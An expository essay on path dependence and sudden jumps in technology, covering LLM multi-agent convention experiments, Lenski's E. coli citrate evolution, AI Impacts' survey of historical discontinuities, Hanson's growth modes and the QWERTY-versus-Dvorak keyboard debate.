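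Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the known result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that when they asked the models, every response described a game between two players rather than a game played in a population. Training may well explain why agents repeat a choice that has just worked, but a memorised result less easily explains why identical groups settle on different letters, or why a few stubborn agents can undo an agreement.

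Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the most useful follow-up on small causes. They recorded how likely a model was to give each answer after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly. In small groups, whichever word got ahead early usually won. The favoured word won more often as the groups grew. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and one pair of words, its share of runs rose from 63 per cent to 72, then 98, then 100. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A claim that luck decided an outcome therefore needs an estimate of how many people were effectively choosing.

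De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, varied the starting point instead. They gave 50 copies of a model one of two opinions each, then repeatedly picked a copy at random, told it what all the others thought and asked for its own view. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

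P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the first opinion's lead as a fraction of the group, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own preference. If h is zero, β acts like a reproduction factor, so a small lead grows when β is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If h is not zero, the group can still get stuck on the opinion it likes less, but only if the preference is weak enough. At β = 2, the limit is an h of about 0.27, which has as much influence as a 27-point lead.

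With one pair of opinions about how to classify gender, groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 always moved to the same side when they started evenly split. When 35 to 40 of the agents started on the other side, identical starts could end in opposite majorities. When 45 did, almost every run ended on that other side. With renewable energy against fossil fuels, every run ended with renewables ahead, whatever the starting split. The same model was very sensitive to small differences on the gender question, but only within a certain range of starting splits, and not at all sensitive to them on the energy question.

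De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 discussing the gender question. The added agents shifted the group's opinion, and the shift lasted after they were removed. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. Thirty-five is not a small number to add to a group of 50, although the researchers write of "small numbers of adversarial agents".

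### Bacteria restarted from frozen samples

All of these experiments start again from the beginning, but an experiment with bacteria can also be restarted from the middle. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. His laboratory has moved them to fresh broth every day since and taken samples every 500 generations, which it can freeze and later revive.

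The bacteria live on glucose. The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved the ability to use it, although billions of mutations occurred in each, according to the abstract quoted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. Then one population did, and its size increased several-fold. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that none of the other eleven had evolved the ability after 70,000 generations.

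One success in twelve is compatible with a probability of change anywhere from about 0.2 to 38 per cent per population. It also leaves two explanations open. The change may have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have needed an ordinary mutation that was useful only in cells that already had certain earlier ones.

Frozen samples can distinguish between these explanations. If the mutation was simply rare, bacteria revived from an early sample should evolve citrate use about as rarely as bacteria from a late one. If it depended on earlier mutations, the successes should come from samples taken after those mutations had occurred. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported the work in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, and the evidence favored earlier mutations. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux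 potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* describes two mutations that together produce full citrate use, and says that evolution apparently could not take this short route until one or more other mutations had occurred.

Yet when researchers built both mutations directly into a strain, it could use citrate fully without the earlier mutations. The first of the two gives only a very weak ability to use citrate on its own, and the earlier mutations were apparently needed for evolution to get past that stage.

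Biologists call this dependence on the past "historical contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* warns that "contingency" can mean either an unlikely event or one that depends on an earlier event. Music Lab shows that outcomes can be unpredictable even from a common start, whereas the bacteria show how an outcome can depend on earlier events. When it does, the pivotal moment may be easy to miss. Anyone watching the flasks would have noticed the citrate users multiply, but the earlier mutation that made it possible for citrate use to evolve had no such visible effect on the population.

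In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) challenged the claim that the change is rare. They proposed that bacteria would soon evolve citrate use, through the same stages, if experimenters selected for it directly, and their bacteria did evolve it rapidly. This doesn't contradict Lenski's result, because his bacteria received glucose every day and a cell that could barely use citrate gained little from it. But it does mean that the figure of one in twelve applies only to *E. coli* under Lenski's daily routine. A step that is improbable in one environment can happen quickly in another that rewards it.

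### What carries over to technology

Salganik and colleagues, who ran Music Lab, point out that when people can see each other's choices, they appear to agree more about what is good, so the reasons for a success seem obvious afterwards. Someone who saw only one of the experiment's worlds could have explained why its top song deserved to win. For the same reason, the merits that historians list after a technology has won are weak evidence that it would win if history were rerun.

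The size of the effect is much harder to transfer. Half of the visitors to Music Lab listened to no more than one song, and a wrong choice lost them a few minutes, whereas a railway choosing a signalling system will test the alternatives. In the repeat with older participants, who listened to twice as many songs, the worlds differed less from each other. This suggests that trying more options weakens the effect, but it is only weak evidence because there were just two worlds to compare. The researchers expected influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and press coverage add to it, so the experiment could overstate or understate the effect.

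The songs were also fixed, so a band that was losing couldn't record a better version or cut its price, as a manufacturer can. Early luck will wear off if the maker of a lagging technology can catch up this way, but it will matter more if the leader's sales pay for better research. None of these experiments can show which effect is stronger, because the options didn't change during any of them.

People in Centola's groups also had no reason to defend the old name, because they gained from matching their partners whichever name won. The owner of an established standard would have a reason to defend it, and could pay a committed minority of its own to do so. Simulations by Centola and colleagues suggest that people with some attachment to the old convention would raise the tipping point only slightly. The researchers did not test organised resistance, which is a much stronger obstacle than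 attachment.

The experiments with people were short as well. Music Lab's two original runs lasted 69 and 83 days. Market shares had levelled off by the end, but conditions never changed during the runs. A stable period can also be misleading. In the bacteria experiment, cells that could not use citrate survived alongside those that could for about 10,000 generations before dying out, so someone who stopped the experiment halfway through that period would have concluded that both types would persist.

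The bacterial result probably exaggerates how much technology depends on accidents, because engineers can take a useless first step for the sake of a valuable second one, which evolution cannot do. Engineers can also aim directly at a goal that nobody has reached, as Van Hofwegen and colleagues did when they selected for citrate use. When many people want the same device and can work towards it on purpose, several often invent it at about the same time. The bacteria are a better guide to cases where the intermediate steps aren't useful in themselves and nobody yet knows what they might lead to.

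## How often technological trends have jumped

Nobody can rerun the history of aviation, but people have recorded how fast aircraft flew, how tall buildings stood and how much energy explosives released. Although these records can't show whether a small event caused a large change, they show how often progress has jumped. That frequency is a natural starting point for judging a claim that progress is about to jump again.

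AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ancient buildings to superconductors. The research group wanted to know whether progress in artificial intelligence was likely to be abrupt, but nearly all of its cases come from other fields.

### Turning a jump into years

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty, which Discover reported as $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. When they described their method, they had investigated about fifty of the suggestions only partly or not at all.

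The researchers then had to decide what to measure in each case. For a cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, they could measure how many pounds one worker cleans in a day or how much it costs to clean a given value of cotton, and one measure can jump without the other. They preferred measures for which they could find data.

A discontinuity is a jump in such a measure, measured in years of progress at the previous rate. To calculate it, a researcher decides whether the past trend looks like a straight line or an exponential curve, works out its average rate, divides the new progress by that rate, and subtracts the years since the previous data point. In AI Impacts' example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

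A measure that grows exponentially at 2 per cent a year takes ln 2 / ln 1.02, or about 35 years, to double, so a sudden doubling is a discontinuity of about 35 years. But if the measure has been growing at this rate for 50 years and a researcher treats the trend as a straight line, the same doubling is a discontinuity of about 80 years.

Because jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, slow trends jump easily and fast ones hardly at all. A jump of 100 years requires a 1.6-fold improvement in a measure that grows by 0.5 per cent a year, a sevenfold improvement in one that grows by 2 per cent a year, and an improvement of about a million billion times in one that doubles every two years.

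AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it equals at least 100 years of progress and moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation. If the earlier trend is sparse or noisy, a jump can be very large by this measure without being robust.

The method does not count catch-up progress, so a dam-burst that only returned a technology to its old trend would not appear in the results. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero (AI Impacts, 2019).

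### Ten large jumps and five moderate ones

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, which 63 separate events produced. Only 15 of those events caused robust ones. Ten were large:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
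| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
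| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The five moderate events in AI Impacts' *cases of discontinuous technological progress* are the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). Excluding *Warrior*, their sizes range from 19 years of progress for the aircraft to 90 for the skyscraper.

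The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power for a given weight. Engineers measure this power by comparing an explosive with the same weight of TNT, which is rated 1. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the rating rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, another eleven doublings, which by a rough estimate would have taken more than 5,500 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under a different interpretation of the earlier trend.

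Yet nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same energy from a 1946 nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 if we count only the expense of making one more bomb, or $111,000 if we spread the whole cost of the wartime programme over the nine bombs produced by then. The TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, which biases the comparison somewhat against nuclear weapons, but the figures give no sign that nuclear weapons made explosions abruptly cheaper.

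AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. The other trends fit this idea. The sixteen that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large discontinuity, though six is a small sample.

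The sizes in the table are much less certain than they look, because they depend on which trend we use. The size of Royal Navy ships grew faster and faster, roughly along a hyperbola. If we expect ships in general to follow the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of 400. The Eiffel Tower was 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure then standing, but about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because builders had barely exceeded the height of the pyramids in over four thousand years.

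Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied ships and journeys around the world himself, ran into the same problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The switch to liners and trains around 1870 made the journey 525 days faster than the previous record. He calculates that this equals 740 years of earlier progress if we count days saved, but 1,986 years if we count every halving of the time as equal progress. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in 1961, the same choice gives either 1 year or 27.5. Grace also expects errors in AI Impacts' data, but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three robust events.

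### Where the jumps came from

Some of these jumps closely resemble a burst dam, with progress building up behind a barrier and then suddenly appearing. Aircraft kept getting faster after 1903, but they could not cross the Atlantic non-stop until their range reached about 1,600 miles, so ships held the record for the fastest crossing. In 1919, Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed entered the record at once. Grace estimates that an aircraft with enough range in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

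Missiles faced an even stricter version of the same barrier. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. In the late 1950s, that speed was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. The first missile able to cross was therefore bound to break the record by a huge margin unless aircraft became much faster first. Grace points out that someone who had tracked rising rocket speeds could have predicted this.

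Other jumps happened only once somebody was willing to pay for them. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, it existed because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. German forces used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. A gun like it may have been feasible for some time, but it fired a small shell inaccurately and wore out its barrel quickly, so it was of little use except to frighten people.

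Nuclear weapons needed new physics as well as a great deal of money. They also show the limits of extrapolation, because the trend in earlier explosives gave no indication of the energy in an atomic nucleus. The few physicists who foresaw the bomb did so by reasoning about the nucleus.

### Famous inventions that left no jump

Several inventions known for changing everything did not produce a large jump in the trend. Penicillin, for example, became the standard treatment for syphilis in the 1940s, and reported American cases fell by about 80 per cent in fifteen years. But AI Impacts found that the largest departure from the earlier trend was equal to only four years of progress for cases and five for deaths. The departure in deaths also came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. In June 1942 there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people.

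The older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90 per cent of patients who completed it. But it took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Early penicillin treatment took about eight days, so the main improvement was that far more people finished treatment.

Deaths also respond slowly to such a change. *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968–2015* (Peterman and Kidd, 2019) reports that before penicillin, syphilis killed 10 per cent of patients within 40 years. Many of those who died in the 1940s must have caught the disease long before, so even a sudden improvement in treatment could have produced a gradual fall in deaths. The smooth curve shows that deaths did not drop suddenly, but it does not show that penicillin was a small step.

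Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is a weaker candidate than its fame suggests. AI Impacts' best guess is a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, but the data are too poor for a robust result. American cotton production grew extremely fast before the gin and at about the same rate afterwards. Two famous advances in AI didn't qualify. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by as much as ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

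### From a list of jumps to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers went looking for trends that seemed to have jumped, so this is not the base rate for technology in general. As an invented example, if only 12 trends out of 1,000 had ever jumped, and public suggestions led researchers to all 12 along with 26 others, they would find jumps in 32 per cent of their sample when the true rate was 1.2 per cent.

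AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The true frequency could still be higher, because it studied some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

The 32 per cent also covers each trend's entire recorded history, which for buildings is thousands of years, while a claim about the present concerns a much shorter period. On average, a trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent in a century and 1 per cent in a decade. These jumps still accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress in an average trend.

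Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps, and judged each one mostly by reading its article. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies, including those in printing, aviation and radar. He then guessed that about a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave about four technologies, or 8 per cent.

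This sample is far closer to random, but the measurements are much weaker. Sempere relied on his own impressions instead of data, and he suspects that his interest in the subject made him see jumps too readily, but he could include technologies that lack good data. He objects that AI Impacts does not count the fall in book prices after the arrival of the printing press as a large, robust discontinuity, and he thinks its requirement for a clear trend excludes real jumps.

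In the discussion below Sempere's survey, a commenter who had worked on AI Impacts' investigation argued that the two percentages measure different things: 32 per cent is the share of promising candidates that had a large, robust jump, while Sempere's 24 per cent is closer to the share of all technologies that would become promising candidates. If so, we should multiply them, which again gives about 8 per cent. The two studies had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of them. Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to correct his estimate. If the true rate is 32 per cent, the chance of finding two jumps among eight technologies is 28 per cent, and the chance of finding three is 27 per cent.

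The commenter also asked what should count as one technology, since robotics is a broad field and condoms are a single product. If each narrow trend has a 1 per cent chance of a jump, a field that contains 50 independent trends has a 39 per cent chance of at least one. The rate for fields could therefore be high even if jumps in any given trend were very rare. Sempere checked his list and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of the broad technologies and the same share of the narrow ones, so his data show no such effect for big jumps. Medium ones were more common in the broad group, at 29 per cent compared with 10 per cent in the narrow group. Which rate to use depends on the choice of reference class, which we can't settle from a list of past cases.

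Sempere also estimated that the average wait for a big jump, among technologies that had one and leaving out printing, was 88 years, counted from the start of the technology or from 1750 if it was older. From this he estimated the yearly chance of a big jump at roughly 1 per cent for technologies that jump at all, and 0.1 per cent for a technology we know nothing else about. AI Impacts' average is the same, but the agreement means little because its sample favours trends with jumps and his does not.

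For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust jump at some point and 2 per cent a year if one occurs, but admitted that he had no principled way to do this. Another participant showed that measuring jumps in years works poorly in such a fast-moving field. The computing power used for leading AI systems was growing so quickly at the time that a secret AI project with ten thousand times the usual budget would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' method would not have counted that as even a moderate discontinuity.

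### Three accelerations of growth

These trends all concern particular technologies. Robin Hanson, who regards ordinary innovation as smooth, has looked for sudden changes in the growth of the whole human economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes two million years of estimated world output as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes. He sees three great accelerations, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

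According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in the roughly two million years before farming, doubling about every 250,000 years. After farming began about 10,000 years ago, the farming population doubled every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. World output over the last century doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as under farming. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson suggests that the change to industry is still unfinished and that the doubling time is slowly approaching six years. The earlier acceleration, when humans appeared, is harder to quantify because Hanson has to compare human population growth with the growth of the largest animal brains.

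The first movers seem to have gained a smaller lead with each acceleration. Only one human species survives, so the first acceleration ended with a single winner. Farming began with a few of the world's 4 million people, and farming communities soon made up most of the world's population. But people in several regions began farming independently, and others learned from their neighbours. Britain industrialised first, but several other countries followed within a few generations.

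The length of a lead matters only relative to the doubling time. A group that enters a new growth mode one doubling time before its rivals about doubles in size relative to them, provided that they then grow just as fast. A head start of 15 years in industry therefore gives the same advantage as one of 900 years in farming. Whether a first mover takes over depends on how quickly others can copy it. Hanson's model also suggests that farming replaced hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the shift to industry smoother. This may also have helped latecomers, since a farming country could gain by trading with an industrial one.

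Three accelerations are very little to generalise from. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that within a century or so the economy will switch to a new mode and double every month or faster. He estimates that growth sped up 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. A speed-up in that range would cut today's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. But even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as these two, it has only a one in three chance of falling between them, because the newest of three such numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest. Hanson also concedes that data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are poor.

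The same history can also be read as one accelerating curve, in which growth has always fed further growth and farming and industry were not separate jumps. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took. The doubling that ended around the year 1000 took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100 and 40. But the curve doesn't fit recent decades well, because doubling times stopped shrinking after about 1975. In a discussion of *does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built a statistical model of long-run growth said the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal debate.

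### Jumps that changed little, and changes without a jump

Many of the largest discontinuities were not pivotal. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. If Brunel had never built it, ships today would probably be much the same size. It laid the 1866 telegraph cable, but Grace doubts that the job strictly required a ship that large. Likewise, after the Egyptians built their tallest pyramids, nearly four thousand years passed before anyone built a taller structure.

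The transatlantic telegraph shows that a jump can be historically important even when it depends on what is measured. The 1858 cable worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay a cable, kept raising money after others had lost interest, and Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast communication forward by years. But he mainly affected the timing. The jump would have been about as large without him, because a telegraph signal would have been far faster than a ship whenever it first crossed the ocean. The size of a discontinuity therefore doesn't show how much depended on one person.

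AI Impacts measured a discontinuity in book production after the invention of the printing press, but it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries, and the data are too sparse to call it robust. The main change was in the growth rate, as production began to double every 43 years instead of every 104. In the first few decades, a graph of production would have shown little out of the ordinary. Over three centuries, though, the old rate would have multiplied output by about 7, and the new one multiplies it by about 126. Even so, the invention may not have been pivotal, because somebody else might have developed a similar press soon afterwards.

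A jump may still be a useful sign that faster progress is on the way. Grace counted a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Those 14 are 70 per cent of the 20 trends that had any discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. Some of it may be an artefact, because when data points are far apart, the first point on a steeper curve looks like a jump.

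Smooth progress can also be abrupt for people who take no part in it. One critic of Sempere's survey asked whether large ships had developed continuously from the point of view of the Aztecs or of Tokugawa Japan. European shipbuilders had improved their ships in small steps, but the Aztecs encountered the result all at once.

A choice between two technologies may not show up in the data. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a few early buyers can decide whether A or B dominates the market. If A and B are equally good, a graph of performance or total sales will look the same whichever one wins.

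## Did accidents decide which technologies won?

To judge whether a contest between two technologies could have gone the other way, historians have to reconstruct it. They have argued longest about the typewriter keyboard, whose top row begins with QWERTY. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that chance events in the late nineteenth century left typists with an inferior layout that nobody has since been able to replace. He admitted that one case can't show how common such outcomes are, but economists have treated it as the leading real example of Arthur's model, in which the order in which buyers arrive can decide which technology takes the market.

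### How QWERTY became the standard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built a writing machine with two friends and applied for a patent in 1867. When the typist struck a key, a metal bar swung up and printed a letter on the underside of the paper. The bars tended to jam when the typist struck keys in quick succession, and because the print was out of sight, the typist might not notice until after typing a string of identical letters. Sholes spent the next six years trying to perfect the machine, and by trial and error he turned an alphabetical keyboard into something close to QWERTY. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production in 1873, finished the layout.

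The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. David estimates that the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines soon appeared that had no typebars to jam. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

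David attributes this to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s as a method for Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could rearrange their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily unlearn a layout. David thinks QWERTY may have needed only a very small early lead, which people's expectations about the winner then magnified.

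This outcome was a mistake only if a better layout existed. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented one in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early, and on "the wrong system".

### The typing tests

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed this account. In a shorter version, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), they describe searching for the Navy study at the Library of Congress and the National Archives without success. They finally found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International, which had its headquarters in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. They compare it with later tests:

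| Test | Typists | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak, 18 given more training on QWERTY | Speed rose by 75 per cent on Dvorak and 28 per cent on QWERTY | Different scoring for the two groups |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak, 10 of similar skill given more training on QWERTY | Dvorak group took over 100 hours to regain its old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group | Small groups of experienced QWERTY typists |
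| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6 per cent faster than before after 104 hours | No comparison group |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists retrained on Dvorak | Up to 97.6 per cent of their old speed after 100 hours | No comparison group |

The Navy researchers compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last. Three people in the QWERTY group had scored zero at the start, so for that group the researchers compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the change to the starting score alone cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half, from roughly 50 per cent to 28. Even 50 is below the Dvorak group's 75, but that group had above-average dexterity, and the study gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion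 studies, and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

Earle Strong, who ran the 1956 test for the US government's purchasing agency, advised against changing keyboards. His test was better controlled than the Navy's, but it had only ten people in each group and is relevant only to whether to retrain people who already type. Even a faster keyboard might not justify retraining them. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5 per cent faster. She would need 2,000 hours of typing to make up the lost time, or 500 working days at four hours a day.

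A beginner has nothing to unlearn, so even a small advantage from the Dvorak keyboard could be worth having, but the evidence on beginners is poor. Time reported that teachers at a University of Chicago school had announced that children learned typing twice as fast on it. But Dvorak's own published comparisons were between 12- to 14-year-olds at a University of Chicago school and students at ordinary high schools, and the two groups took different tests and had classes of different lengths.

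The Navy's figure of ten days is also hard to reconcile with David's own explanation of lock-in. He argues that employers had little reason to retrain typists because the typists could take the new skill to another firm. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would lose money only on a typist who left within a fortnight. The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why, in that case, no insurance company with 3,000 typists had changed keyboards.

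David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets correct their failures, then takes the lack of a correction as proof that there was no failure. His objection holds if the advantage is small, because a firm might not recover the cost of retraining before its typists left. It is much weaker if the advantage is large, because a big office could have bought the machines, trained its own staff and kept the gain. The lack of any such office on record makes a large advantage very unlikely. So does the fact that few computer users have switched to the Dvorak layout, although switching requires almost nothing but retraining.

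### Whether the layout was an accident

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that Sholes kept his typewriter from jamming by putting letters that rarely follow each other in English on neighbouring typebars. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, they count only 146 places where QWERTY would have made two neighbouring bars strike in succession, compared with 2,358 for the Dvorak layout on the same machine. They conclude that QWERTY was a near-optimal design and not an accident of history.

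Neil Kay, one of the two, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), where he wrote that his probability calculations and electronic searches strongly supported David's arguments. Both conclusions are defensible because "accident" has two meanings. If it means a thoughtless choice, QWERTY was clearly not one. But David uses "historical accident" for any cause unrelated to the issue that later mattered, even if somebody acted deliberately. Sholes arranged the letters to suit a mechanism that most of the industry abandoned after about 1900, and typists have used his arrangement ever since on machines that don't need it.

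Galbraith and Kay reply that QWERTY also suits the hands, because it makes typists alternate between left and right. They tried ten other ways of swapping letters that would have kept the typebars from jamming, and none did better. But ten is a tiny sample of the possible layouts, and they scored each one on only the ten most common pairs of letters and the five most common triplets. The inventors' letters provide little evidence either. Some 600 documents contain only a few minor remarks on the layout, and Galbraith and Kay attribute the lack of discussion to trade secrecy. In one letter from 1872, Sholes's partner James Densmore told his stepson that the change of keyboard made "but little or no difference".

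An accident in the ordinary sense might still have decided the contest of the 1880s. In the popular story, the accident was a typing match in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, used a Remington to beat Louis Taub, who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. McGurrin's victory is said to have permanently established the Remington's QWERTY layout.

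Liebowitz and Margolis searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many typing contests. McGurrin won one in New York in August 1888 at 95.8 words a minute, but the runner-up reached 95.2. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and a colleague reached 129 blindfolded. The Caligraph company arranged the demonstration, so these speeds aren't comparable with McGurrin's, but they do show that he was not the only touch typist and that one match in Cincinnati settled very little.

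Liebowitz and Margolis infer that other keyboards competed with QWERTY and could not surpass it. But the record speeds on the Caligraph also count against that explanation. If experts were about equally fast on both layouts, speed can't have decided between them. The larger stock of Remingtons or the habits of typing teachers may have decided it instead.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide claims like David's into three kinds according to how much harm the past has done. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects, but no better choice was available. Their example is someone who parts his hair on the left for life because he happened to start that way. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known that it would. In third-degree path dependence,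 somebody knew or could have found out that another path was better, and people didn't take it even though they had a workable way to do so.

The evidence supports at least first-degree path dependence for QWERTY. If the Dvorak layout is a few per cent faster, the case is second-degree, because nobody had designed that layout when the industry standardised. David's claim that the industry chose the wrong system is third-degree, and the evidence for it is weak. He thought a rival layout of the 1890s was more sensible, but he cites no test in which people typed faster on it.

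Third-degree cases are rare partly by definition. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of getting everyone to switch together as a real cost, so a loss that is too expensive to repair doesn't qualify. But an accident can decide an outcome without causing any loss. Chance may pick one of two equally good keyboard layouts, and that layout may then last for over a century. The effect is still small, because typists would have done about as well with the other layout.

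The theoretical part of their argument is that the owner of a better technology has a reason to prevent lock-in. In the earlier example of identical buyers, everyone chose technology A, which was worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, over B, which was worth 8 plus 3 for each earlier adopter. But B's owner can pay the first buyer slightly more than 2 to take it. B is then worth 11 to the next buyer, compared with 10 for A, and everyone follows. The owner can recover the money from later customers.

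Timing matters a great deal. If 50 people have already adopted A, the owner of B must pay 18 buyers a total of about 477 before anyone will choose B without being paid. Dvorak was in this position when he patented his keyboard, some forty years after the industry had begun to settle on QWERTY.

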